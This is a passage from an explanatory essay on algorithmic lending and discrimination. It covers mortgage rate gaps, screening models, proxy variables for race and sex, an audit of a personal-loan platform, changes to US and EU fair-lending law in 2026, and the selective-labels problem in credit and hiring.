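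Lenders charged Latino and African American borrowers 7.9 basis points more than other borrowers at the same risk on home-purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinance loans. On a $200,000 mortgage, that is $158 or $72 a year. In 2019 Bartlett and colleagues put the total extra interest at $765 million a year. Both gaps are small, but the home-purchase gap is larger than the 4.5 basis points that machine learning added to the Black-White gap in a simulation.

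A gap in interest rates may not reflect a gap in total cost, because American borrowers can pay an upfront fee for a lower rate. If some groups do so more often, their rates will look better than their overall deals. The same study also estimated that, from 2009 to 2015, discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million applications from minority borrowers.

Online lenders replace the loan officer with an algorithm, so they are a good test of whether discrimination comes from the officer. By 2018, Quicken's online Rocket Mortgage had the largest mortgage volume in the country, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*. Bartlett and colleagues found no discrimination in online lenders' approvals, but minority borrowers still paid higher rates.

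This split makes sense if lenders are after profit. A lender loses money by refusing a borrower who would have repaid, but makes money by overcharging one who doesn't compare offers. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that algorithms may charge more where competition is weak, or to borrowers who shop around little. Either practice could raise prices for Black and Latino borrowers without the algorithm knowing anyone's race, if those borrowers more often live in places with few lenders or accept the first offer they get. Automation may still have helped indirectly, since the study found that discrimination was declining, and online applications make it easier to compare lenders.

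### When a lender knows what a borrower would pay

Data about a person's willingness to pay affect prices differently from data about her risk. Suppose a lender breaks even at 7.4% on each of 100 equally risky people. Eighty would accept a rate of up to 8.4%, and the other 20 up to 11.4%. If the lender has no rivals and can't tell the two groups apart, it makes the most profit by charging everyone 8.4%. If data reveal who belongs to which group, it charges the 20 people 11.4%, and its profit rises by 60%. All of the extra profit comes from those 20 people, and no borrower gains.

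If 40 of the 100 would accept 11.4%, the lender without data earns more by charging 11.4% and losing the other 60. With data, it offers those 60 people 8.4%. Data can therefore widen access to loans without benefiting borrowers, because the lender charges each of them the most they will accept.

Competition limits this, because a borrower won't accept 11.4% if she knows that another lender offers 7.5%. A rival doesn't need the data to undercut the lender, since everyone in the example is equally risky. Data about willingness to pay are therefore valuable mainly where a lender has no rivals or borrowers don't compare offers.

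Data about risk can protect a lender from competition. On their old records, Bea and Carl both appeared to have a 4% risk, but Bea's true risk is 2% and Carl's is 6%. Suppose two lenders compete for them, and that if only one has the new data, the other must announce its rate first. The table shows what Bea and Carl pay.

| Who has the better prediction | Bea pays | Carl pays |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lender | 6.7% | 6.7% |
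| One lender | just under 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Both lenders | 5.3% | 8.1% |

When one lender has better information, its rival can't safely offer 6.7%. The informed lender would offer Bea slightly less and leave the rival with Carl, who is unprofitable below 8.1%. The rival must therefore charge 8.1%, so the informed lender can win Bea at just under that rate. It earns about 2.8 points more on Bea than it needs to, and she pays more than she did before anyone knew she was safe. In practice, lenders often make offers without seeing each other's, so the rival would sometimes win Bea and the informed lender would keep less. Still, the example shows why borrowers benefit more from better predictions when several lenders have them.

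*Competition and Selection in Credit Markets*, a Becker Friedman Institute research summary, describes evidence that more competition among lenders is associated with higher loan prices for high-risk car buyers. In the underlying model, this happens because competing lenders screen less. A $1 million screening system adds $10 to the cost of each loan if the lender makes 100,000 loans and $100 if it makes 10,000. When many lenders split a market, each has less reason to invest in telling good borrowers from bad, and good borrowers pay more to cover losses on bad ones. The research suggests that antitrust regulators might tolerate some concentration in these markets, or that lenders could share the cost of developing screening tools.

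### Who is left at the most expensive lenders

When a cheap lender turns people down, they usually try a more expensive one, so each lender's decisions change the mix of people who apply to the next. Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025) built a theory of this process in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*.

In their model, good borrowers repay and bad ones default. Borrowers also differ in how opaque they are, meaning how hard it is for a lender to tell whether they are good or bad. An opaque good borrower might have irregular documents, while an opaque bad borrower might have immaculate ones. Lenders can pay to make their screening more precise. In one version of the model, a lender that spends nothing judges the most transparent half of borrowers correctly, and a lender with a precision of 0.6 judges the most transparent 80% correctly. Each lender mistakes the remaining good borrowers for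 bad and the remaining bad ones for good. A less precise lender therefore makes every mistake that a more precise lender makes.

Borrowers apply to the cheapest lenders first and move on if refused. The market then divides into three segments.

Lenders with modest screening offer a single low rate. They accept good borrowers who are easy to recognise and bad borrowers who look good. They refuse many obviously bad borrowers, as well as good borrowers who are hard to recognise.

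Lenders with more precise screening pick out some of the good borrowers whom lenders with lower rates missed. Few of these borrowers default, but the lenders charge more to cover the cost of screening, so borrowers who are harder to assess pay higher rates.

Some lenders charge the highest rate and don't screen applicants. They serve the good borrowers who are hardest to identify, along with the obviously bad ones. Farboodi and colleagues compare this segment to loan sharks and high-rate credit cards. Its good borrowers are no more likely to default than those at the cheapest lenders, but they pay more because no lender finds it worthwhile to identify them.

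The rate that opaque good borrowers pay depends on how many bad borrowers remain in the same segment. In an invented example, 100 opaque good borrowers and 25 bad ones remain, the bad ones repay nothing, and the lender's money costs 4%. The lender breaks even at a rate of 30%, because the 100 who repay must cover the cost of lending to all 125. With 15 bad borrowers the rate would be 20%, and with 40 it would be 46%. Good borrowers in the expensive segment therefore benefit when cheap lenders accept bad borrowers by mistake.

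Sharing more data can therefore hurt the borrowers who pay the highest rate. The paper models data sharing as a fall in the cost of screening relatively transparent borrowers. If only the crudest screening becomes cheaper, new lenders enter the cheap segment and accept many of the opaque bad borrowers. This leaves fewer bad borrowers for the expensive lenders, and the highest rate falls. If better screening also becomes cheaper, new lenders take mostly good borrowers from the cheap segment. More bad borrowers then move on to the expensive lenders, and the highest rate rises. The paper's abstract mentions only the harmful result.

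Farboodi and colleagues treat artificial intelligence as a fall in the cost of judging the borrowers whose risk is hardest to assess. New lenders then pick good borrowers out of the most expensive segment and charge them less. The borrowers who stay behind also pay less, even though losing the good borrowers makes the remaining pool riskier.

The rate falls because the lenders already in that segment have committed their money and can only change their rates. With the same amount to lend and fewer customers, they accept a lower profit. The paper presents this as a short-run effect, and it seems unlikely to last. If half of the 100 good borrowers left and the lenders could withdraw their money, the break-even rate for the remaining 50 good and 25 bad borrowers would be 56%. A rate that high would give the new lenders a reason to serve more of them, but those whom AI still misjudged would be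 worse off than before.

In October 2026 the economists published a newer version, *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2026). It compares a market in which lenders misjudge the same people with one in which their mistakes are unrelated, according to a news article about the paper, *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* (Nordqvist, 2026). If each of three lenders wrongly refuses 20% of good borrowers, all three refuse 0.8% of good borrowers when their mistakes are unrelated and 20% when their mistakes are identical.

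In the model, when lenders make similar mistakes, the average borrower may pay more even if each lender is as accurate as before. The rate at a given level of screening skill can fall, but more people end up in the expensive segments. This matters if many lenders buy the same score or train similar models on the same credit records, since someone misjudged by one lender will have trouble with the others too. Nordqvist also reports that data sharing can still help or hurt the borrowers who pay most, which agrees with the analysis in the earlier version.

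The model does not include race or income. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are noisier for minority mortgage applicants, which suggests that minority borrowers would more often be the opaque ones. The model cannot be used to estimate how much this would affect their rates.

### When better-informed lenders leave a market

There is less evidence than theory about how better-informed lenders affect prices. Some of the more useful evidence comes from places where such lenders left. In *Regulating Credit*, Cherry (2024) studied American personal loans from nonbank lenders. States differ in how strictly they enforce limits on interest rates and how closely they license and examine these lenders. In stricter states, lenders with advanced screening technology tended to leave. Those that stayed relied more on traditional credit scores and knew less about which borrowers would default.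 Prices rose, and subprime borrowers (people with low credit scores) got less credit.

That fits the idea that informed lenders lower prices for people whose scores understate how reliable they are. It also means a limit on interest rates can raise the rates some people pay. But when a lender leaves, the market loses a competitor as well as the lender's information, and either loss could raise prices. The results also don't show how much Black or low-income borrowers in particular would gain from better-informed lenders, since many people with low scores are neither.

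## How neutral data stand in for race and sex

American lenders must leave race and sex out of their scoring models, but the remaining variables still contain information about both. Inferring race added little to the overall accuracy of Fuster and colleagues' mortgage predictions, but it can change an individual borrower's price considerably. Two or three ordinary variables are enough for this to happen.

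### How a neutral variable gains weight

In an invented example, a lender has 200 borrowers, half in group A and half in group B. Group A has 20 renters and 80 homeowners, and group B has the reverse. A homeowner in group A has a 4% risk of default. Renting adds 2 percentage points to that risk, and belonging to group B adds 6, for some reason the lender doesn't record, such as having fewer relatives who can help in an emergency. A model that uses both housing status and group finds exactly these weights.

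Now the law bars the model from using group membership, so it can only compare renters with owners. Renters default at a rate of 10.8% and owners at 5.2%, so the weight on renting rises from 2 points to 5.6. Group B makes up 80 of the 100 renters and 20 of the 100 owners. The extra 3.6 points are the difference between those shares, 0.6, multiplied by the 6-point group difference.

Suppose the lender then buys shopping records. Among both renters and owners, 90% of group B and 10% of group A shop at a certain chain. Within each group, the chain's customers default no more often than anyone else. A model that can't use group membership gives shopping there a weight of 4 points, and the weight on renting falls to 3.7.

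| Borrowers | Number | Actual default rate | Average prediction from renting | Average prediction from renting and shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, owners | 80 | 4% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Group A, renters | 20 | 6% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| Group B, owners | 20 | 10% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Group B, renters | 80 | 12% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| All of group A | 100 | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| All of group B | 100 | 11.6% | 9.7% | 10.7% |

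With renting alone, the model recovers less than half of the 7.2-point difference between the groups. Adding shopping raises this to three-quarters, and with enough such variables the model would predict almost as if it knew the group. Until then, it understates group B's risk on average and overstates group A's. It misjudges people most when they are unusual for their group. A renter in group A has a 6% risk but gets a prediction of 10.8% because most renters belong to group B, while the model rates owners in group B as much safer than they are.

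We can test whether a variable has its own link to repayment by comparing people within the same group. Renters default more often than owners in both groups, so knowing that someone rents helps the lender predict default even when it already knows their group. The chain's customers default no more often than their neighbours in either group, so shopping there only indicates group membership.

Lam (2024) uses this distinction in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* to sort the data lenders might buy. He would exclude facts such as names, hair length or musical taste, which can predict repayment only through race or sex. He regards bank records and rent payments as direct measures of creditworthiness. Education and ZIP code fall in between, because they affect a person's ability to repay but also depend partly on race.

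For these in-between variables, Lam proposes training the model with race included, so that education is weighted only by how well it predicts the outcome among people of the same race. The lender then enters the same race for every applicant when scoring them. This works only if people of different races share the same values of a variable. Almost no White students attend historically Black colleges, so a model can't separate the effect of attending one from the effect of being Black. Lam would remove or replace that value.

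In the example, Lam's method would cut the weight on shopping to zero and the weight on renting to 2. If the lender then enters group A for everyone, the average prediction is 5%, but 8% of borrowers default. To break even, the lender has to add about 3 points to every prediction. The average prediction is then 7.4% for group A, whose actual default rate is 4.4%, and 8.6% for group B, whose actual rate is 11.6%. Both averages are wrong by 3 points, compared with 1.9 points for the model that used renting alone. Removing the proxy effect makes the model treat individuals more consistently but leaves it worse calibrated for each group.

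Lam's sorting also seems too favorable to financial data. Renting does affect default in the example, yet the model gave it extra weight when group membership was left out. Bank records would also get extra weight if they differed between groups and group membership still predicted default after the model accounted for them.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem at a large American online platform for unsecured personal loans. Software alone decides whom to approve and what to charge. The platform gave the researchers its full set of risk variables, which outsiders rarely see.

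Coots and colleagues compared profits across groups rather than default rates, because default rates can differ between groups even if a lender treats everyone alike. Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most accepted members of one group have a risk near 3% and most accepted members of another have a risk near 8%, the groups will default at different rates under the same rule. A lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same on each group, since riskier borrowers pay higher rates. If it earns more on one group, it has probably charged that group too much for its risk.

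They measured the internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the repayments are worth what the lender paid out. On 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, the platform earned 7.7% on Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on men and 9.1% on women. So, relative to their risk, Black borrowers paid less than the other racial and ethnic groups, and men paid less than women.

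The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, but this does not appear to explain its lower returns on loans to men and Black borrowers. Its target returns for these groups were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent them. The gaps also remained when Coots and colleagues used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate the returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for. This suggests the gaps did not arise just because men and Black borrowers shopped around and accepted only good offers.

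The researchers found a better explanation in the predictions. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained their own model on the same variables, without race or sex. Their model understated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overstated the risk of women. The platform's prices suggest that its own model made the same errors. Among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

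When Coots and colleagues added race and sex to their model, it became calibrated for every group. The changes they estimate for approvals and prices are:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 point | little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | little change |

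On a $10,000 loan at 20%, an extra 0.8 percentage points of interest would cost about $150 over three years. The added information barely improved the model's ranking, raising the AUC from 0.665 to 0.667.

This is compatible with Bartlett and colleagues' finding that minority mortgage borrowers paid more at the same risk, though the two seem to conflict. Robert Bartlett worked on both studies. The mortgage lenders did not bear the default risk, so their overcharge had to come from something other than misjudging it, whereas the personal-loan platform did misjudge the risk.

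Neither the platform nor the researchers knew anyone's race or sex. American rules generally forbid lenders to ask (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). The exceptions are mortgages, where another law requires lenders to ask, and voluntary tests of their own compliance. These tests are rare, possibly because lenders fear creating evidence against themselves. The platform therefore estimated each person's race from their surname and address, and their sex from their first name.

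Wrong guesses about race usually make groups look more alike. If 80% of the labels were right in two groups of equal size, a true gap of 2 points in returns would appear as 1.2. Guessing race from addresses could also make the gap look too large, because part of the apparent effect of race may be an effect of living in a particular neighbourhood.

The main analysis covers only people who got a loan, so a lender that turned away Black applicants at random but priced the remaining loans fairly would pass a profit test. Loans made in 2019 were also still being repaid during the pandemic, when relief payments changed who could repay. The direction of the errors is more believable than their size, because Bakker and colleagues also found that credit scores understate default among Black people. Coots and colleagues cite a study of subprime borrowers in which credit scores overstated women's risk.

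### Forbidding inputs

American law on lending discrimination began by restricting what lenders may consider. When Congress wrote it in the 1970s, loan officers judged applicants one at a time, and some lenders required a single woman to find a male co-signer. A rule against considering sex was an obvious answer. Such rules are also easy to understand, and applicants don't have to wonder whether their race or sex counted against them.

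The rule works less well with a model, for the reasons in the example. Extending the ban to proxies doesn't fully solve the problem either. If regulators forbade the shopping record, the weight on renting would rise from 3.7 back to 5.6 points. They would then have to forbid renting too, and the lender would lose a fact that does help predict default.

The dispute over Upstart's use of education shows how hard it is to separate a useful predictor from a stand-in for race. According to Kumar and colleagues, several Democratic senators criticised the consumer bureau's 2017 decision not to act against the company. They argued that using education could lead to discrimination against minorities, and that such decisions should not protect a lender from anti-discrimination law. Advocacy groups complained that the bureau had not tried to replicate Upstart's fairness analysis. Upstart could answer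 that education did help it find borrowers who repaid, as Di Maggio and colleagues later reported. Both arguments can be correct, since a degree may raise someone's earnings and also hint at their race.

In December 2020 Upstart, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an outside monitor. The firm found a substantial gap in approvals between Black and White applicants. It also concluded that a different model might narrow the gap while still serving Upstart's business needs. Upstart and the firm disagreed about how much accuracy the company should have to give up, and they were still at an impasse when the firm issued its final report in March 2024.

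### Testing outcomes and searching for other models

Regulators can instead ignore the inputs and look at the results, but the answer depends on which result they choose. A common measure is one group's approval rate divided by another's. In employment cases, a ratio below 80% is a conventional warning sign. Suppose the lender in the example considers only whether applicants rent, and refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 8%. It accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 25%, which suggests bias against group B. But it charges everyone it accepts for a 5.2% risk of default, while those from group A default at 4% and those from group B at 10%. A test that compares profits would therefore find that the lender favours group B.

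Kumar and colleagues note that courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, which helps separate discrimination from differences in risk. But someone must decide what counts as qualified, and the lender's model may get this wrong. The profit test avoids that problem and needs only the payment records and some estimate of each borrower's group. However, it does not cover people who never got a loan.

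A less ambitious approach is to look for a model that predicts about as well and treats groups more equally. The two models in the audit had nearly the same AUC, but their approval rates for Black applicants differed by three points, so lenders may have room to choose. A lender could train many versions, drop those that predict too poorly and use the most equal of the rest. Upstart's case suggests that the hard part is agreeing on how much accuracy to give up. A lender that must accept a less accurate model may refuse more good payers or charge more, but one that need not accept any loss of accuracy can reject nearly every alternative.

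The search also requires the lender to know or guess applicants' race while building the model, even if the finished model doesn't use it. Supporters see the search as ordinary quality control, while critics consider it a form of discrimination because the lender chooses a policy for its racial results.

### Using sex or race openly

Coots and colleagues' results make a reasonable case for letting a lender use sex. Doing so would raise women's approvals by 1.5 points without raising their average rate, and would correct an error that costs them money. The Mexican study by Chioda and colleagues is weaker support. Separate models for men and women raised women's simulated approvals, but the extra cardholders were probably fairly risky.

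When applied to race, the same argument has the same problem as adjusting credit scores by group, because Black borrowers who repay would bear much of the cost. Someone who cares about equal prices at equal average risk might accept this, but someone who thinks a person shouldn't pay for her group's average would reject it. The second person could consistently reject using sex too, even though that would leave women worse off.

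American law already makes one exception, which lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as they don't count an elderly applicant's age against her. Congress evidently did not consider every use of a protected characteristic equally objectionable.

### American law in December 2026

The two federal statutes that matter most are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers every kind of credit. Both forbid disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender that raised prices for Black applicants would break this rule even if its predictions were accurate.

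Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than another without a good enough reason. According to Kumar and colleagues, a plaintiff suing a lender first identifies a policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender may answer that the policy meets a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the lender refused to use an available, less discriminatory alternative. This last step gives lenders a reason to search for less unequal models.

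For decades, the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it in April 2026, effective July 21, and gives its reasons in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied heavily on that law's wording on making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which refers to the effects of an action. The credit act only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the bureau reads this as covering intent alone. It also worries that lenders who fear lawsuits will consider race when designing policies, or avoid new methods that would help more people get credit.

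Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also note that the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's clause on home loans, even though that clause doesn't mention effects. The bureau replies that the clause has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless unless such claims were possible, and that the credit act contains nothing similar. The bureau has a respectable argument on the wording alone, but the legislative history supports its opponents, so the case depends largely on how much weight that history deserves.

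The change matters a great deal for proxies. Supporters of the rule say a lender who deliberately picks a variable to stand in for race is still discriminating on purpose. But nobody intends to discriminate when a model gives four points to a shopping record because the customers mostly belong to one group. Disparate impact was the main federal tool for challenging such models outside housing. Under the bureau's reading, a borrower could still use it to challenge a model for mortgages but not one for personal loans like Upstart's.

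The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. That removes one of the few lawful ways to use these characteristics openly to help a disadvantaged group.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Fair-housing groups and two companies that help lenders test their models for discrimination sued in Washington in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027. The blog's writers expect the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. In October, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed a second case in Boston.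 NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a statement from lawyers on their side, argues that discrimination persists in new forms as lenders adopt AI.

Berry reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Borrowers can still try to bring their own, because judges don't have to accept an agency's reading of a statute. Two federal appeals courts have held that the credit act allows such claims, though the bureau objects that neither analysed the text. Two others have assumed that it does without deciding the question.

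States are moving in the opposite direction. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026). New Jersey's broad disparate-impact rule took effect in late 2025 (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*), and the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block it. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the industry's complaint that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A national lender may therefore have to test its model for unequal effects in some states and be wary of acting on the results.

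### European law

The European Union still prohibits both kinds of discrimination, which it calls direct and indirect. Under its directives on race and on sex, if a lender's neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, the lender must show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The EU is also strict about direct discrimination. In 2011 its Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not charge men and women different premiums, even where sex helped to predict claims.

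Since November 20, 2026, a newer directive on consumer credit has barred lenders from judging consumers by sensitive data, including ethnicity and health, or by data from social networks. A European lender therefore could not copy some of the digital-footprint models that researchers have tested elsewhere, but the directive leaves many possible proxies available.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Their makers must check training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The act also lets makers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, which addresses the difficulty American auditors face when they have to guess people's race. Before using such a system, a lender must assess how it could affect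 people's fundamental rights.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed those covering credit scoring to December 2, 2027. Until then, European borrowers have to rely on older anti-discrimination laws and data protection rules.

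## Missing outcomes, changed behaviour and pressure to share data

Profit tests and searches for fairer models both depend on records of who repaid, and those records cover only people who got a loan. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, just as an employer never sees the work of someone it turned away. Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. People also react to how lenders and employers judge them, which changes the data.

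### How a wrong belief survives

Suppose a lender refuses any group whose default rate it estimates to be above 12%. It has made 20 loans to people who drive or deliver for apps, and three of them defaulted, so it estimates their default rate at 15% and stops lending to them. Their true default rate is 6%. At that rate, about one lender in nine would see three or more defaults in 20 loans by chance. Since the lender makes no more loans to app workers, it gets no new repayment data on them, and its estimate stays at 15%.

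If instead none of the 20 had defaulted, the lender would have estimated the risk as near zero, kept lending and discovered the true, higher rate within a few hundred loans. Pessimistic errors therefore last longer than optimistic ones, and they are most likely for groups the lender has little data on.

Buying more data about existing customers doesn't help. Suppose the lender adds bank records, and most of its customers have salaries. For salaried customers, irregular deposits often mean a lost job, so the model learns to treat such deposits as a warning. App workers nearly always have irregular deposits, so the new data lowers their rating further, and the lender has no repayment records for them that could show the rating is wrong.

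*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, "perpetual underestimation", in which employers hire nobody from a group after an initial period even though its members are as skilled as anyone else.

Whether an early preference lasts can also depend on whether a job makes successes or failures visible. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm can employ only one of two nearly equal workers and starts with the one it slightly prefers. In research, the visible events are successes, so a short spell without one lowers the firm's opinion of the first worker and gives the other a turn. For a night watchman, the visible events are failures, so every quiet night improves the firm's opinion of him, and the other worker may never get a chance. Lending resembles the watchman's job because the visible event is a default,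 but a lender with enough money can try both borrowers.

### Lending to people the model would refuse

The direct remedy is to accept some applicants whom the model would reject. In the example, the lender could lend $1,000 each to 100 randomly chosen app workers at 12.7%, the break-even interest rate for a 12% default risk. If its estimate of a 15% default rate is right, it should lose about $2,200. If the true rate is 6%, it should make about $4,400 and find a group of profitable customers. In that case, there is a less than 1% chance that more than 12 of the 100 default, which would leave the lender's wrong belief in place.

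A German online lender, Monedo (earlier called Kreditech), did something similar by lending to some randomly chosen applicants without scoring them. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that 1,967 such customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those accepted in the usual way. Some of them would have passed the scoring anyway, so those the lender would have refused probably defaulted two to three times as often as accepted customers, which means its scoring was broadly right about them as a group.

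Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used Monedo's random loans to test ways of evaluating models without such an experiment. When they judged a model on accepted customers alone, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12. The error fell to 0.01 when they used an existing score to give each refused applicant a probability of default, simulated outcomes from those probabilities many times and averaged the results.

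Training a better model on guessed outcomes was harder. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter cut the AUC from 0.798 to 0.668, while the best method raised it to 0.817. Kozodoi and colleagues call the potential of training on such guesses modest. They expect more benefit from evaluating models properly, and estimate that a lender using their evaluation method to decide how many people to accept could raise its profit by about 8%. But the method needs a reasonable starting guess about refused applicants, and a lender can check that guess only by making real loans.

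Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, studied loan refusals at a South African lender that charged 200% a year. Loan officers sorted rejected applicants into hopeless and borderline cases, and a computer randomly selected some of the borderline ones for approval. The officers approved 53% of those selected, which led to 172 loans. Of these, 71.5% were repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the lender's ordinary loans to new customers. Karlan and Zinman estimate that the extra loans still earned about $32 each, so the lender had been turning away some profitable borrowers. But the officers chose whom to approve from the computer's list, and may have picked the best of the borderline cases.

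Small first loans make this kind of test cheaper. In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) worked with a Nigerian phone lender to find out whether its loans harmed people. The lender approved 4% of new applicants whatever their credit score. Its first offers ranged from about $3 to $35, and customers who repaid could borrow more. After about three months, approval had improved people's reported well-being, mainly by reducing depression, and the researchers could rule out large effects on income or spending. These were short-term effects of loans that cost 15% to 22% a month, and 23% of the borrowers surveyed defaulted at least once.

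A lender that approves some applicants it would normally refuse, to learn whether they repay, can also limit how far below its usual standard it goes. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) shows that a lender that never approves such applicants can end up with a standard that is too high and accept too few people from minority groups. The paper proposes setting a floor below which the lender never experiments, and controlling how often it experiments between the floor and its usual standard.

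Employers can build the testing into the model. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm to compare three ways of choosing whom to interview, including a standard model and an exploring model. The standard model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model picks those whose chance could be highest, given the margin of error. If one applicant's chance is estimated at 30%, give or take 2 points, and another's at 25%, give or take 10, the standard model picks the first and the exploring model picks the second, whose chance could be as high as 35%.

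| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewed applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard model disadvantages people the firm knows little about, as the noise formula predicts for a strict requirement. The exploring model counts that uncertainty in their favour. Its hiring success was five points lower than the standard model's, but far higher than the recruiters'.

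Li and colleagues faced the selective labels problem because they could see outcomes only for people the firm had interviewed. To estimate the figures above, they gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the ones each model chose. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed promising qualities that weren't in the models' data. But the firm assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random, and the people chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had no such insight. The measure of success is a weaker point, since being hired reflects the firm's own judgment, including any prejudice its interviewers have. Job ratings and promotions gave results in the same direction, but were available for only a small subset of workers.

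### How past treatment enters the record

Being refused a loan can leave a person with less credit history. In South Africa, borderline applicants marked for approval by the computer were 7.6 percentage points more likely than other borderline applicants to have a credit score a year later, and 6.7 points more likely after two years. Only about half of those marked for approval received the loan, so the effect of getting a loan was roughly twice as large. Applicants who had scores had about the same scores in both groups. Having a score raised an applicant's chance of approval by 19%, so one refusal made the next more likely.

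The outcomes in the record can also reflect how lenders treated people. Suppose two groups would both have a 5% risk of default on an interest-free loan, and each percentage point of interest adds half a point to that risk. Lenders charge the first group 11.9%, and about 11% default. They charge the second group 20%, perhaps because few lenders operate where its members live, and 15% default. A new lender that studies these records will conclude that the second group is riskier, although the difference comes entirely from the higher interest rate.

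If the new lender uses these records to set prices, the error shrinks. A 15% default rate justifies charging 15.3%. Only 12.6% of borrowers default at that price, which justifies charging 13.3%, and so on down to 11.9%. But if the lender refuses anyone above 12%, it accepts the first group and rejects the second, so it never sees the repayments that would correct the error.

Collection practices have a similar effect. If two people each miss a phone bill, and one company offers a payment plan while the other passes the debt to a collector, the missed bill may appear only on the second person's credit record. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* describes digital lending in sub-Saharan Africa, where many borrowers default because of temporary shocks and then lose access to credit. If lenders refuse someone credit after one bad month, that person can't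 build the later repayment record that would show the month was unusual.

### Low expectations and the reason to invest

People decide how much to train, save or study partly based on whether they expect a reward, so how others judge them can affect how skilled or reliable they become. The examples so far leave out this effect.

Fang and Moro set out a 1973 model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which employers pay to test each candidate for a skilled job and pay wages only to those who pass. Each hire's output also has to cover the cost of testing the candidates who fail, so the wage equals a skilled worker's output minus the average testing cost per hire, which is the cost of one test divided by the skilled share of the group. Suppose output is 100 and a test costs 10. Skilled workers earn 87.5 in a group where 80% are skilled, but 50 in a group where 20% are. If unskilled jobs pay 40,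 training is worth 47.5 to the first group and only 10 to the second. If 80% of people in either group would train for a gain of 47.5 and 20% would train for a gain of 10, this gap can persist even if the groups started out identical.

A cheaper test would remove this trap. If the test cost 2, the second group's wage would be 90 even with only 20% of the group skilled. Training would then be worth 50, so at least 80% would train.

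Fang and Moro point out that nobody unskilled would apply for a job that pays nothing to those who fail the test, so the employers in Arrow's model would have little reason to test anyone. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) avoids this problem by assuming that employers never see who trained and rely on an imperfect signal.

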